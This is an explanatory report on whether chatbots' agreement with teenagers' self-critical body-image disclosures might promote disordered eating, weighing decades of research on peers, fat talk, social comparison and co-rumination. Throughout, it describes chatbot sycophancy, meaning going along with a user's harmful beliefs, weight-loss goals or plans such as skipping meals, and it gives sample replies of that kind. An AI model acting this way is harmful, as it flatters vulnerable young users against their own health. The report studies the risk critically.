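# Chatbot agreement with teenagers' body-image disclosures and disordered eating: how far research on peers applies

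## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Eating disorders are psychiatric illnesses that disturb how a person eats and, usually, how they think about their weight and shape. The best known are anorexia nervosa (severe restriction of food, with an intense fear of gaining weight), bulimia nervosa (binges followed by purging or other attempts to undo them) and binge eating disorder (binges without such attempts). People with these illnesses attempt suicide more often and die earlier than the general population, according to *Risk factors for eating disorders* (Barakat, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 284 studies.

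Disordered eating means harmful eating or weight-control behaviour, such as severe restriction or purging, whether or not it meets the criteria for a diagnosis. Body dissatisfaction means negative feelings and judgements about one's own weight, shape or appearance. Many people have it and never develop an eating disorder, so evidence that something lowers a teenager's opinion of their body does not by itself show that it changes how they eat.

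Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, place the usual onset of eating disorders in adolescence and young adulthood. During these years, people are forming an identity and are unusually sensitive to what their peers think, and their self-control is still maturing while their emotional reactivity is already high. Barakat and colleagues list early puberty among the factors linked to anorexia and bulimia. They also report that a person with an affected relative is about 11 times as likely to develop anorexia as someone with no family history, which counts against any account that blames conversation alone, whether with a friend or a machine. They cite a study in which patients waited more than five years, on average, between their first symptoms and seeking treatment, and a teenager can go much of that time without telling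 any adult.

Some teenagers confide harsh thoughts about their bodies to a chatbot, either a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a companion chatbot built for friendship, romance or emotional support. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five adolescents use consumer AI tools for emotional support or mental health guidance. Chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user's views, framing or wishes even when that conflicts with the facts or the user's interests. The worry is that a chatbot will agree with a teenager's harsh remarks about their body, and that this agreement will push them towards disordered eating, much as certain friends and pro-eating-disorder communities can.

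In *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who work on eating disorders and sorted the risks they described into seven categories, one of which is the reinforcement of negative self-beliefs. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI safety in conversations about eating disorders, likewise warns that sycophancy can lead assistants to validate a user's maladaptive beliefs. Both warnings concern what could happen. The interviews recorded expert judgement about risk and did not track chatbots' effects on a group of teenagers.

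### Four links

The worry is really a chain of four claims:

1. Teenagers disclose distress about their bodies to chatbots.
2. The chatbot agrees with what they disclose.
3. The agreement strengthens a harmful belief or behaviour.
4. It does so by a process that also operates among peers.

The one-in-five estimate is limited evidence about disclosure. It covers emotional support of every kind and doesn't show how many of those conversations touch on weight or shape. It may also miss some that do, since a teenager who asks for a diet might not think of that as seeking support.

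Researchers can study whether the chatbot agrees by sending it prepared messages and grading the replies, without involving teenagers. The difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement.

The worry about chatbots depends mainly on the claim that agreement strengthens a belief or behaviour, which is also the hardest claim to establish. In the terms Barakat and colleagues borrow, a correlate accompanies an outcome, a risk factor precedes it, and a causal risk factor changes it when manipulated. Agreement would have to be a causal risk factor. Most of the research on adolescents and generative AI is cross-sectional, as Nagata and colleagues acknowledge, meaning that it measures everything at a single moment and can reveal only correlates. Unhappy teenagers may seek out chatbots more, for example. The effect of agreement also depends on what the teenager would have done otherwise. It could be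 worse than a conversation with a sensible aunt but better than a night on a pro-eating-disorder forum.

The link to peers differs from the others because the harm does not depend on it. A chatbot could worsen someone's eating in a way that friends could not, for instance by being available to discuss the subject at any hour and for any length of time. The link matters because psychologists have studied friends and body image for decades but chatbots for only a few years, and findings about friends could stand in for the missing findings about chatbots if the process is the same. Otherwise, the claim that agreement does harm has to rest on evidence about chatbots alone.

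### Social comparison and the tripartite model

Much of the peer research starts from social comparison theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1954. Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, since acting on a wrong estimate of either can be harmful. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (Taylor and Lobel, 1989) summarises how they do this. People prefer an objective standard, and when they have none they compare themselves with others, especially similar people, because those comparisons are more precise. A junior tennis player learns more about their own ability from a comparison with another junior than with a champion. By the same logic, classmates give a teenager a very good standard for judging their own body, because they are the same age, but also a harsh one.

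Festinger also described a "unidirectional drive upward". Some later writers took this to mean that people compare themselves with those who are slightly better off, which became known as upward comparison. Others developed the idea of downward comparison, in which people protect their self-esteem by comparing themselves with someone worse off. In a 1966 experiment that Taylor and Lobel describe, Hakmiller told people that a personality test had revealed a high level of hostility towards their parents. Those who received the more threatening version compared themselves with someone who had scored even worse. The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory in an interview study, where 63 of 73 cancer patients made more downward comparisons than upward ones. Yet cancer patients also preferred the company of patients who were doing well, so the people someone seeks out can differ from those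 they compare themselves with.

The troublesome comparisons for body image are usually upward, with people who seem closer to the ideal. Someone who believes that everyone around them is thinner also has no one to compare downward with.

The tripartite influence model includes comparison as one part of how body dissatisfaction arises. Ito, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image*, describe its three sources of pressure as family, peers and media. Family and peers exert pressure through teasing and critical remarks, and media do so through images and advice. These pressures work partly through comparison and partly through internalisation, which is accepting a social ideal such as thinness as one's own standard. The resulting body dissatisfaction raises the risk of eating disorder symptoms. Researchers have since added body talk, which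 is everyday conversation about weight and shape, to the peer part of the model. Self-critical body talk, such as "I'm so fat", is called fat talk.

*The tripartite influence model of body image and eating disturbance* (2006) reports that the model fitted data from 391 teenage girls well, replicating an earlier test with 325 girls in the sixth to eighth grades. In the earlier test, comparison and internalisation accounted statistically for all of the parents' influence on body dissatisfaction but only part of the peers' influence, a finding that bears directly on chatbots. Either something else about peers was at work, or the questionnaires missed some of the comparing. Results also differ between countries. In a study of girls aged 12 to 18 that Ito and colleagues cite, family pressure was associated with internalisation in Australia, China, India and Iran, but peer pressure was associated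 with it only in the Australian and Indian samples. A good statistical fit shows that the correlations are consistent with the proposed chain, but it cannot show by itself that the causes run in that order.

### Whom you measure yourself against, and who answers you

Comparison means measuring yourself against other people, while peer validation is how someone responds to what you say. A girl can feel worse when a thin classmate walks past without speaking, or when a friend of any size tells her "yeah, I've noticed". The tripartite model groups both under "peers", and that confusion carries over into the worry about chatbots.

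Festinger wrote that people judge how well they run by comparing their times with other people's, but depend heavily on others' opinions to judge how well they write poetry, which has no clear measure. Appearance involves both kinds of judgment. Bodies can be roughly ranked by size, but there is no objective measure of whether a body is "disgusting", so a listener's opinion can matter. A chatbot has no body for teenagers to compare with their own, but its replies might still influence how they see themselves. Findings about comparison would not show how strong that influence is.

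Winecoff and Klyman put the two processes in a single category, "reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons", but their interviews show how much the two can differ. Clinicians said they sometimes avoid group therapy, especially with adolescents, because patients may compete over who is the sickest. Winecoff and Klyman note that AI systems do not provoke rivalry between people in that way. A chatbot can still supply material for comparison, for example by rating a user's looks or generating an image of an idealised body, but doing so is different from agreeing with a disclosure.

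The evidence on eating disorders that Nagata and colleagues review has the same gap. One study, of 600 Pakistani students, linked exposure to AI-generated content with lower body satisfaction and identified social comparison as a key step between the two. Nagata and colleagues use sycophancy mainly to explain other problems, such as psychosis and risky behaviour. The Pakistani result is therefore evidence about exposure to AI-generated content, not about whether a chatbot's agreement contributes to disordered eating.

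Some evidence suggests that seeing thin-ideal images and talking about bodies have separate effects among people too. Ito and colleagues followed 386 female university students in Japan for four weeks. Those who saw more thin-ideal images online internalised the thin ideal more by the end. The researchers had expected fat talk to amplify this effect, but it did not. This null result doesn't support treating exposure and conversation as a single influence, though it is weak evidence about younger teenagers because the study was short and the students were about 19 on average.

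### One disclosure, five replies

Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot, "Everyone in my class is thinner than me. I look disgusting. I'm going to start skipping lunch."

This is a body-image disclosure, a statement in which someone confides how they feel about their body or what they plan to do to it. It makes a factual claim about classmates, which is also an upward comparison, and it contains a verdict ("disgusting") and a plan. It also implies a feeling, probably shame, and the goal of being thinner. A reply can address any of these without addressing the others.

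| Kind of reply | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | "That sounds really painful to carry around all day." | Acknowledges the feeling |
| Belief agreement | "It does sound like you're bigger than the others." | Endorses the claim or the verdict |
| Agreement with the goal | "Wanting to slim down is a great goal." | Endorses becoming thinner |
| Agreement with the plan | "Skipping lunch sounds like a good start." | Endorses the harmful behaviour |
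| Reassurance | "You're not disgusting! I'm sure you look amazing." | Contradicts the verdict, to comfort |

All five replies are friendly. A teenager could feel after any of them that the chatbot was on their side, and a researcher who asked users whether the reply was "supportive" might well get a yes for each. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a paper on emotional support from language models, makes the general point that a model can endorse someone's interpretation of events in warm, validating language, and tone alone then hardly distinguishes this from emotional validation.

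Agreement with the goal is probably the easiest kind to miss, because it can look like a correction. A chatbot might respond that skipping lunch is a bad idea and that a balanced diet is a healthier way to lose weight. That response rejects the plan but accepts that the teenager should lose weight, without any information about their health. *Safer for Whom?* warns that guidance on diet, exercise or weight can look benign and still reinforce the vulnerabilities behind an eating disorder. Nandini Datta, one of the clinicians Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, observed that casual dieting in children and adolescents sometimes escalates quickly into extreme restriction.

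When a teenager calls their body "disgusting" and a chatbot replies "I'm sure you look amazing", the chatbot is disagreeing, although people often call such flattery "sycophantic". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a user's incorrect claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user directly. The chatbot's reassurance is sycophantic praise. It may be hollow, because the chatbot has never seen the teenager, and it may do harm of its own, but it does not confirm the teenager's low opinion of their body.

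That paper's definition of agreement also shows why body image is hard to test. In its experiments, a reply counts as sycophantic only if a correct answer exists and the model demonstrably knows it. There is no correct answer to "I look disgusting", and the chatbot cannot check anything about the classmates. Whoever grades the reply must decide whether endorsing the belief serves the teenager, which takes clinical judgement.

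The question "is validation by chatbots harmful?" therefore can't be answered as it stands. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) sorts replies into five levels by their stance towards the user's perspective, and treats validation as a problem only when it is excessive. Such a scale suits a message that contains a single opinion. It works less well for the lunch disclosure, which contains both a feeling and a plan. Three cheerful words about the plan could do more harm than a paragraph of sympathy for the feeling, so what the reply validates seems to matter more than how much it validates.

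*FIGS* (2026), a method for scoring sycophancy over several turns of conversation, comes closer. It separately scores whether the model's judgements follow the evidence and whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. In its example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model can point out that nothing shows intent while ignoring the frustration, or acknowledge the frustration and wrongly agree about the intent. A model that learns to stop giving in can also become cold and dismissive, which would look like progress if only sycophancy were scored. With the lunch disclosure, the equivalent would be a chatbot that refuses to endorse the plan but doesn't acknowledge the person's feelings.

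These behaviours are separable but tend to occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models trained for warmth with their original versions on factual questions. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher, and the gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion. Those questions had checkable answers, unlike a teenager's opinion of their own body. Still, if warmth and agreement rise together in the products teenagers use, researchers who found more disordered eating among users of warmer chatbots could not tell from a survey which of the five replies was responsible.

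## What research on friends and body image shows

Research on friends rarely separates these replies either. Researchers have mostly asked young people how often they come across talk about weight, then checked whether those who hear more of it also have more disordered eating. Sehrawat and Schneider (2026), in *Weight talk and its association with disordered eating in children and adolescents*, pooled 70 such studies, with 155,163 participants and a mean age of 13.6. Their definition of "weight talk" is broader than conversation between friends. It includes teasing, criticism, encouragement to lose weight and young people's remarks about themselves, and it can come from parents and siblings as well as peers.

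### The link between weight talk and disordered eating

The pooled correlation between weight talk and disordered eating was 0.27, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Weight talk therefore accounts statistically for about 7% of the variation in disordered eating (0.27 squared). The rest reflects measurement error and other differences between teenagers. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 teenagers in the upper half for weight talk would also be in the upper half for disordered eating, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

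Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. Sehrawat and Schneider take this as a sign of publication bias. Results also vary widely between studies. For negative talk, Sehrawat and Schneider estimate that the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.12 to 0.67, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group of teenagers.

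The correlation depends less on who is talking than one might expect:

| Source of the talk | Number of correlations | Pooled correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 21 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Peers | 49 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Friends and peers measured together | 21 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Mother | 100 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Father | 54 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Siblings | 8 | 0.22 | 5% |
| The young person | 15 | 0.46 | 21% |

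The gap between friends and mothers is well within the margin of error, so these figures don't show whether friends' remarks do more or less harm than parents'. Only young people's own talk differed significantly from the reference category, talk from the family as a whole. Saying harsh things about your body might make you believe them more firmly, or it might just be something that people with disordered eating do.

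Very little of this evidence concerns a teenager who confides in someone. Of the 460 correlations, 173 were for teasing, 108 for encouragement to lose weight, and only 74 for two-way conversation. The pooled correlation was 0.34 for conversation and 0.26 for one-sided comments, but the difference was not significant. Sehrawat and Schneider coded who spoke, whom the talk was about, whether it was negative and what form it took, but not whether a listener agreed with a disclosure. Their figure of 0.27 therefore does not estimate the effect of agreement.

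Positive remarks had almost no correlation with disordered eating (0.01). That result comes from only four studies, which counted rather different things as positive, from "You don't need to lose weight" to appreciation of what a body can do. This is too little evidence to conclude that encouragement is useless.

Teasing may be more closely related to how people feel about their bodies than to how they eat. *Appearance-related teasing, body dissatisfaction, and disordered eating* (2010), an earlier meta-analysis, reports an effect size of 0.39 for weight teasing and body dissatisfaction, from 50 results and 10,618 people. Sehrawat and Schneider report 0.22 for teasing and disordered eating. The comparison is rough because the two analyses drew on different sets of studies, but one would expect a weaker link with eating if many teenagers feel worse after teasing and only some of them change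 how they eat.

Most of the 460 correlations are cross-sectional, and the rest are longitudinal. Sehrawat and Schneider give the cross-sectional share as 83% in their text, but the counts in their table imply about 77%. The longitudinal correlation was 0.24, close to the overall figure. Measuring the talk before the disordered eating helps show the direction of influence, but a teenager who already had symptoms at the start could both attract more comments and have worse disordered eating later. No experiments met the inclusion criteria.

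### Comparison shows a stronger link than talk

The link between comparison and body image is better documented. In *Social comparison as a predictor of body dissatisfaction* (2009), Myers and Crowther combined 189 effect sizes from 156 studies and found that people who compared themselves with others more were less satisfied with their bodies. The relationship was stronger in women than in men and weakened with age. It did not differ by study design or by whom people compared themselves with.

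A newer synthesis, *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026), covers 305 studies and 126,702 people. Its pooled effect is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41, which means social comparison accounts for 16% of the variance in symptoms, more than twice the share for weight talk. The association was stronger for upward comparisons and in samples with more women and girls.

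Some of that difference probably comes from the questionnaires. One scale that produced larger effects asks people how much they compare their bodies, eating and exercise with those of others, and people who pay close attention to what others eat are already preoccupied with food. Even so, the comparison effect is large enough to justify caution about findings on "peer influence", since a friend who complains about her weight is also someone to compare yourself with.

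### Experiments with a few minutes of fat talk

In 2003, Stice, Maxfield and Wells directly tested the effect of fat talk in an experiment that Shomaker and Furman (2007) describe in *Same–Sex Peers' Influence on Young Women's Body Image*. Female undergraduates each met a thin young woman who seemed to be another student but was working for the researchers. She complained to some participants, chosen at random, about how overweight she was and said she intended to lose weight. She discussed a neutral topic with the rest. Those who heard the complaints became less satisfied with their bodies. Becker, Diedrichs and colleagues (2013) report in *I'm not just fat, I'm old* that the exposure lasted three to five minutes and the effect was medium-sized.

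Because participants were randomly assigned to hear the complaints or not, their earlier feelings about their bodies can't explain the result. But Shomaker and Furman point out that any conversation about bodies might have had the same effect, since the control group's conversation never raised the subject. The speaker was also thin, and hearing someone thinner than herself complain of being fat might make a woman feel worse about her own body.

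*Thin or Overweight Women's Fat Talk* supports the suspicion that a speaker's body, and not only her words, affects how other women feel about their own bodies. In that experiment, women looked at photos of thin or overweight women paired with either fat talk or positive statements about the pictured women's bodies. Fat talk from either group lowered viewers' body satisfaction, but it did so most when it came from thin women. Positive statements by thin women also had a negative effect, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of their fat talk.

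Shomaker and Furman designed their own experiment to deal with both problems, and it comes closer than Stice's to the question of agreement. Eighty female students, with a mean age of 20.7, believed they were taking part in a study of mood and body image. While the experimenter was out of the room, each overheard a two-minute conversation between two research assistants posing as participants. The assistants were of average size and wore sweatshirts to make their shapes less noticeable. The first assistant made broadly the same complaint about her body in both versions of the conversation, but the second assistant's reply differed. In one version, she reinforced the complaint and urged the first to eat better and exercise. In the other, she encouraged the first to feel better about how she looked.

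On average, the reply made no difference to the listeners' body satisfaction. But women who were especially prone to comparing their appearance with other people's, and those who cared most about their looks, became less satisfied after the reinforcing reply and more satisfied after the encouraging one. Women's initial body satisfaction did not affect how they responded, which is surprising because one would expect those who already disliked their bodies to be the most easily hurt.

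These subgroup findings are fragile. Shomaker and Furman tested four personal characteristics against three outcomes, and four of the 12 combinations were statistically significant. They acknowledge that some of these results may be due to chance. The changes were also small, since a woman's score before the conversation almost perfectly predicted her score afterwards.

A more basic limitation for understanding confiding is that the experiment measured the effect on a bystander, not on the woman who complained. Shomaker and Furman considered it unethical to pressure participants directly, and they suggest that direct pressure, or pressure from a friend, might have a stronger effect. Their reinforcing reply also endorsed the complaint, the goal and a plan all at once. A reply that endorsed only the complaint might have had a different effect.

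Written replies can also affect onlookers. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Gender and Cultural Differences in the Relationships between Self-Esteem Contingency, Body Talk*, describe two experiments with Facebook profiles in which researchers varied whether peers' messages encouraged or discouraged weight loss. In one, encouraging messages lowered body satisfaction among Japanese participants but not American ones, while discouraging messages improved well-being in both groups. In the other, discouraging messages had an effect in South Korea but not in the United States. How much peers' written replies matter seems to depend on where the reader lives.

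### Answering fat talk with fat talk

People often respond to a friend's fat talk with some of their own. Ito and colleagues review experiments in which women who heard fat talk were more likely to criticize their own bodies than women who heard a conversation about another topic, such as clothes. One explanation is that people do this to belong. If everyone else at the table is complaining about their thighs, a woman who says she likes hers may seem conceited.

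In *An experimental investigation of the consequences and social functions of fat talk*, Cruwys, Leverington and Sheldon (2016) studied 85 women aged 17 to 25 who came in pairs of friends. They randomly assigned each woman to hear her friend engage in fat talk, positive body talk or neutral talk. Hearing fat talk increased attitudes and feelings associated with disordered eating, including body dissatisfaction and the intention to diet. Positive body talk had none of these effects.

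The effect of hearing fat talk disappeared statistically once the researchers accounted for how much each woman joined in. One interpretation is that people persuade themselves by speaking, because a woman has to find a fault in her body before she can say "ugh, me too, look at my stomach."

It is too soon to conclude that listening is harmless, because Cruwys and colleagues randomised what the friend said but let each participant decide whether to join in. The women who said the most may have spoken up because the conversation had already upset them, so speaking may not have caused their distress. To find out, researchers would need to assign some women to join in and others to stay quiet.

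The same study found that participants rated friends more favourably when they thought those friends were following the group's norms, whether the group was for or against fat talk. Positive body talk was acceptable in both kinds of group. Friends' approval can therefore discourage fat talk in groups that disapprove of it, just as it sustains fat talk in other groups.

A survey by Becker and colleagues gives a rough measure of how closely joining in is related to eating problems. They gave adult women nine short scenes, such as one in which friends changing for an exercise class complain about their stomachs and thighs, and a woman responds by naming something she hates about her own body. Participants rated how often they would do the same. Their scores had a correlation of 0.54 with symptoms of eating disorders, accounting for 29% of the variance. The correlation is close to the 0.46 that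 Sehrawat and Schneider report for young people's talk about themselves, and in both cases the symptoms may well come before the talk.

### How friends usually answer

The evidence suggests that friends usually don't agree with each other's complaints about their bodies, which makes it harder to treat an agreeable chatbot as a tireless version of a friend. Becker and colleagues asked women to write an imagined conversation with a specific friend who begins, "Ugh, I feel so fat". Each participant wrote her own reply, the friend's response and a final reply, and the researchers sorted what she wrote into themes. A conversation could contain several themes, so the figures in the last column add up to more than 100%.

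| Theme | What it involves | First reply | Anywhere in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Telling the friend she isn't fat | 63.9% | 64.75% |
| Probing | Asking why she feels that way | 13.1% | 15.75% |
| Empathy | Saying that she or others can relate | 12.65% | 23.15% |
| Evidence | The friend argues that she really is fat | – | 50.5% |
| Discounting | One of them rejects the other's denial | – | 28.7% |
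| Action | Suggesting something to do about it | – | 26.7% |
| Disengaging | Trying to stop the conversation | – | 13.0% |
| "I'm fat, you're not" | Turning the complaint on oneself | – | 6.75% |

Nearly two thirds of the women began by contradicting their friend. In the terms used for the lunch disclosure, this was reassurance, not belief agreement. The researchers had no theme for a plain "yes, you are", so any such replies were presumably among the 10% of first replies that fitted none of the three main themes.

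Denial did not usually convince the friend who had complained, though. In half of the conversations, she responded with evidence that she was fat, and in more than a quarter someone dismissed her friend's denial, for instance by calling it politeness. In more than a quarter, someone also suggested a course of action, such as eating better. A friend can therefore deny the complaint and still agree with the goal of losing weight.

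The script in Shomaker and Furman's experiment also looks unusual compared with these conversations. Shomaker and Furman based it on research into how young women talk and tested it beforehand, but in the first replies that Becker and colleagues collected, friends rarely reinforced the complaint openly. Experiments on reinforcement may therefore show what happens in a fairly rare kind of conversation.

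The percentages are only a rough guide to how friends talk. The 914 participants were women aged 18 to 87, with an average age of nearly 37, and 14-year-olds could talk to each other differently. Each participant also wrote both sides of the dialogue, and people probably imagine themselves as kinder than they are. The scripts contain much less mutual complaining than the experiments would suggest, with only about 7% including "I'm fat, you're not".

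### Do friends change each other or choose each other?

Suppose that two 15-year-old friends are both dieting and worried about their weight at the start of the school year. One may have drawn the other into it, which is influence. They may also have become friends partly because they both already dieted, which is selection. A survey finding that friends are alike does not show whether influence, selection or both made them so.

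Shomaker and Furman cite earlier studies, going back to 1988, that link a young woman's body dissatisfaction or disordered eating to the habits of the people around her. They note that most of this evidence was correlational. Women who are unhappy with their bodies may gravitate towards peers who value thinness, and may be quicker to notice pressure that others would miss. Friends also share surroundings. Two girls who join the same strict dance class might both begin to diet without either having affected the other.

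Studies of friendship networks can separate these explanations better than a single survey can. Researchers ask everyone in a school year to name their friends and report their own dieting, then ask again some months later. If pupils who diet tend to befriend others who were already dieting, that points to selection, whereas pupils growing more like their existing friends points to influence. They have to estimate both at once, because friendships and eating habits change together, and they still need to account for shared surroundings like the dance class.

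Sehrawat and Schneider's correlation combines any effects of selection and influence, and only influence is relevant to how a listener affects a teenager. Cruwys and colleagues avoided this problem because their participants had chosen their own friends but not which kind of talk those friends would engage in that day. Selection therefore can't explain the difference between the groups, though the study doesn't show how much friends change each other over a school year.

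Sharpe and colleagues examined whether fat talk makes people unhappy with their bodies or unhappy people talk that way. Their meta-analysis, *Is Fat Talking a Causal Risk Factor for Body Dissatisfaction?*, covered 23 years of research, according to the blog post *Fat Talk and Body Dissatisfaction* (2013). Choi and colleagues report that it combined 24 studies and found that fat talk went with greater dissatisfaction in long-term studies but not in short-term ones. The short-term finding fits poorly with Stice's experiment but is consistent with Shomaker and Furman's, where the average effect was also nil. Short-term results seem to depend heavily on who is speaking and what the control group hears, which may help explain the difference.

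A later meta-analysis, *Fat Talk and Body Image Disturbance*, used 35 studies to estimate the relationship in both directions. It concludes that fat talk is more plausibly a risk factor for problems such as body shame and dissatisfaction than a consequence of them, but notes that there are few longitudinal and experimental studies. There is also evidence for the other direction. In *Fat talk is predicted by body dissatisfaction and social comparison*, Pollet, Dawson and colleagues report two replications of an earlier finding that women who are less satisfied with their bodies engage in more fat talk. The most likely explanation is probably a loop in which dissatisfaction prompts fat talk and fat talk then deepens the dissatisfaction, though no single study here follows the same people through the whole loop.

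### Teenagers, students and boys

The studies that come closest to showing cause and effect mostly involve people older than the teenagers this report covers. Stice, and Shomaker and Furman, studied university women, and Cruwys and colleagues studied people aged 17 to 25. The figures on how friends answer come from adults of all ages. The evidence on younger teenagers comes mainly from surveys.

Age could matter in either direction. Sehrawat and Schneider found no significant difference by mean age, but all their samples were children or adolescents, so they could not compare teenagers with adults. Myers and Crowther found that comparison is more closely tied to dissatisfaction at younger ages, so studies of students might understate that link in teenagers. Their finding does not show that teenagers are also more sensitive to a friend's reply.

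Choi and colleagues surveyed 982 girls and 993 boys aged 12 to 16 in Austria, Belgium, Spain and South Korea. Teenagers who reported more negative body talk thought less well of their bodies, and those who reported more positive talk thought better of them. Teenagers whose self-worth depended on their appearance reported more negative talk. Studying reciprocity requires separating what teenagers said about their own bodies from what they heard from friends, but the questionnaire combined the two. The researchers also used schools they could get access to rather than a random sample.

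Boys are less well studied than girls, and they may complain about different things. About 68% of the young people in Sehrawat and Schneider's analysis were female. The correlation did not differ significantly between samples with more girls and samples with fewer, but this test could miss a sex difference because it compares whole samples rather than the boys and girls within them.

Many boys want to be more muscular rather than thinner, so research on men has looked at "muscle talk", or complaints about not being muscular enough. *Translation and validation of a Chinese version of the body talk scale* (He and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that link muscle talk in men to dissatisfaction with their muscles, disordered eating and expectations of using steroids. In the four-week study by Ito and colleagues, among the 216 male students, those who engaged in more fat talk at the start had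 internalised an athletic ideal more strongly by the end. Among the women, it was muscle talk that predicted the same change.

Findings on positive talk are also mixed. In a Belgian study cited by He and colleagues, adolescent boys and girls who engaged in more positive talk were less likely to adopt thin or athletic ideals. But in a study of French-Canadian girls, which He and colleagues also cite, more positive talk was associated with more disordered eating.

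Sehrawat and Schneider included studies of body talk only if the talk was explicitly about weight or body size. A boy's remark to his friends that his arms are too thin might count under that rule, but a remark that he needs more muscle definition probably would not. Their pooled figure may therefore miss much of what boys say to each other about their bodies.

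## What different replies do to a person who confides

Research on body talk mostly measures what young people hear. Even Shomaker and Furman, who varied a friend's reply, measured its effect on a bystander. Evidence on how a reply affects the person who confided has to come from research on depression, anxiety, delinquency and psychotherapy. That research describes four ways a friendly answer could do harm, and each points to a different kind of reply.

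### Co-rumination

Co-rumination means repeatedly going over problems and bad feelings together without moving towards a solution. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in 2002 to describe a pattern in young people's friendships, in which friends speculate about what else might go wrong and encourage each other to keep talking. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* places co-rumination between rumination and self-disclosure. This helps to explain its mixed results, because confiding brings people closer while rumination tends to prolong a bad mood.

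In a study published in 2007, Rose and two colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Those who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends. Among girls, co-rumination also predicted increases in symptoms of depression and anxiety, which in turn predicted more co-rumination. A girl could therefore feel better understood by her friend and still be more depressed six months later, so her belief that the talks helped is weak evidence that they did.

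Confiding itself does not seem to cause the harm. Malamut and Andrews (2026), in *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, asked 579 Finnish pupils, aged 14 on average, which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with. To measure co-rumination, they had the pupils rate statements for each classmate, such as whether the two of them kept talking about a problem after both knew all the details. Pupils who named more confidants had slightly fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, while pupils who co-ruminated more with their confidants had more symptoms. Having more confidants and co-ruminating more were both associated with closer, more satisfying friendships. Co-rumination was also higher when two pupils named each other than when only one named the other.

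These links are weak. Co-rumination accounted for about 5% of the variation in symptoms, and unhappy pupils may remember their conversations as gloomier than they were. In a repeat survey a few weeks later, the link with co-rumination held, but the apparent benefit of having more confidants was statistically significant only after adjusting for age and gender.

Some teenagers co-ruminate a lot without obvious harm. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* cites a study that found two groups of heavy co-ruminators. Both felt well supported, but one had more depressive symptoms and the other had fewer. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, a study of early adolescence, co-rumination appeared to protect socially anxious pupils somewhat. The risk may be greatest for teenagers who are already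 struggling. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that support was associated with a relative increase in symptoms over time among pairs of friends who had more symptoms, and with a relative decrease among other pairs.

All of these results concern depression and anxiety. Christensen and Haynos (2020), in *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, found no studies of general co-rumination in people with eating disorders, though they treat fat talk as co-rumination about the body. *Longitudinal associations between response-style strategies and abnormal eating behaviors/attitudes in adolescents*, a one-year study, suggests that rumination and the drive to be thin reinforce each other. But it measured private rumination, so it doesn't show that talking with someone has the same effect.

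*Peer Relationships and Social Media Use in Adolescents with Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Lavell, Oar and Rapee, 2024) directly measured co-rumination about appearance in adolescents aged 12 to 17 who had body dysmorphic disorder, an anxiety disorder or no mental disorder. Body dysmorphic disorder is a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that other people cannot see or consider slight. Like an eating disorder, it involves intense distress about the body, but it is a different diagnosis. The groups averaged 21, 20 and 22 respectively on a scale from 12 to 60, so all three reported little co-rumination about appearance, and the differences between them were negligible.

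With about 25 adolescents in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Lavell and colleagues also note that people with body dysmorphic disorder often hide their worries about appearance. The teenagers with the worst thoughts about their bodies may be the least likely to discuss them with a friend. An earlier survey of 387 adolescents, which Lavell and colleagues cite, did find that those with more symptoms of the disorder talked about appearance more often, but its questions covered any conversation about looks.

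Emotional validation is a good first reply to the lunch disclosure. If co-rumination is the danger, validation becomes harmful when the listener offers nothing else and every message acknowledges the pain and invites the teenager to say more about it. Belief agreement would make this worse by supplying new faults to discuss. Agreement with the plan is harder to classify, because co-rumination by definition lacks a solution and skipping lunch is a kind of solution. A researcher who looked only for endless problem talk could therefore miss agreement with the plan, the most dangerous reply.

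### Reassurance and the return of doubt

A teenager who says "I look disgusting" may be hoping to hear "no, you don't". Christensen and Haynos describe how seeking reassurance can become a habit. The answer reduces anxiety, and the relief makes the person more likely to ask again. Many people then start to doubt the answer, perhaps because they suspect the friend was only being polite, so they ask once more. Repeated asking strains the relationship, and later answers may be less comforting.

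People who seek reassurance are trying to find out whether something they fear is true, while people who seek support are asking for help coping with the fear. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively*, explored both in 20 interviews with people who had either obsessive-compulsive disorder, which involves intrusive thoughts and rituals, or severe anxiety about their health. None of those with health anxiety reported seeking support. Someone used to asking only whether a fear is true may not think to ask for help coping with it.

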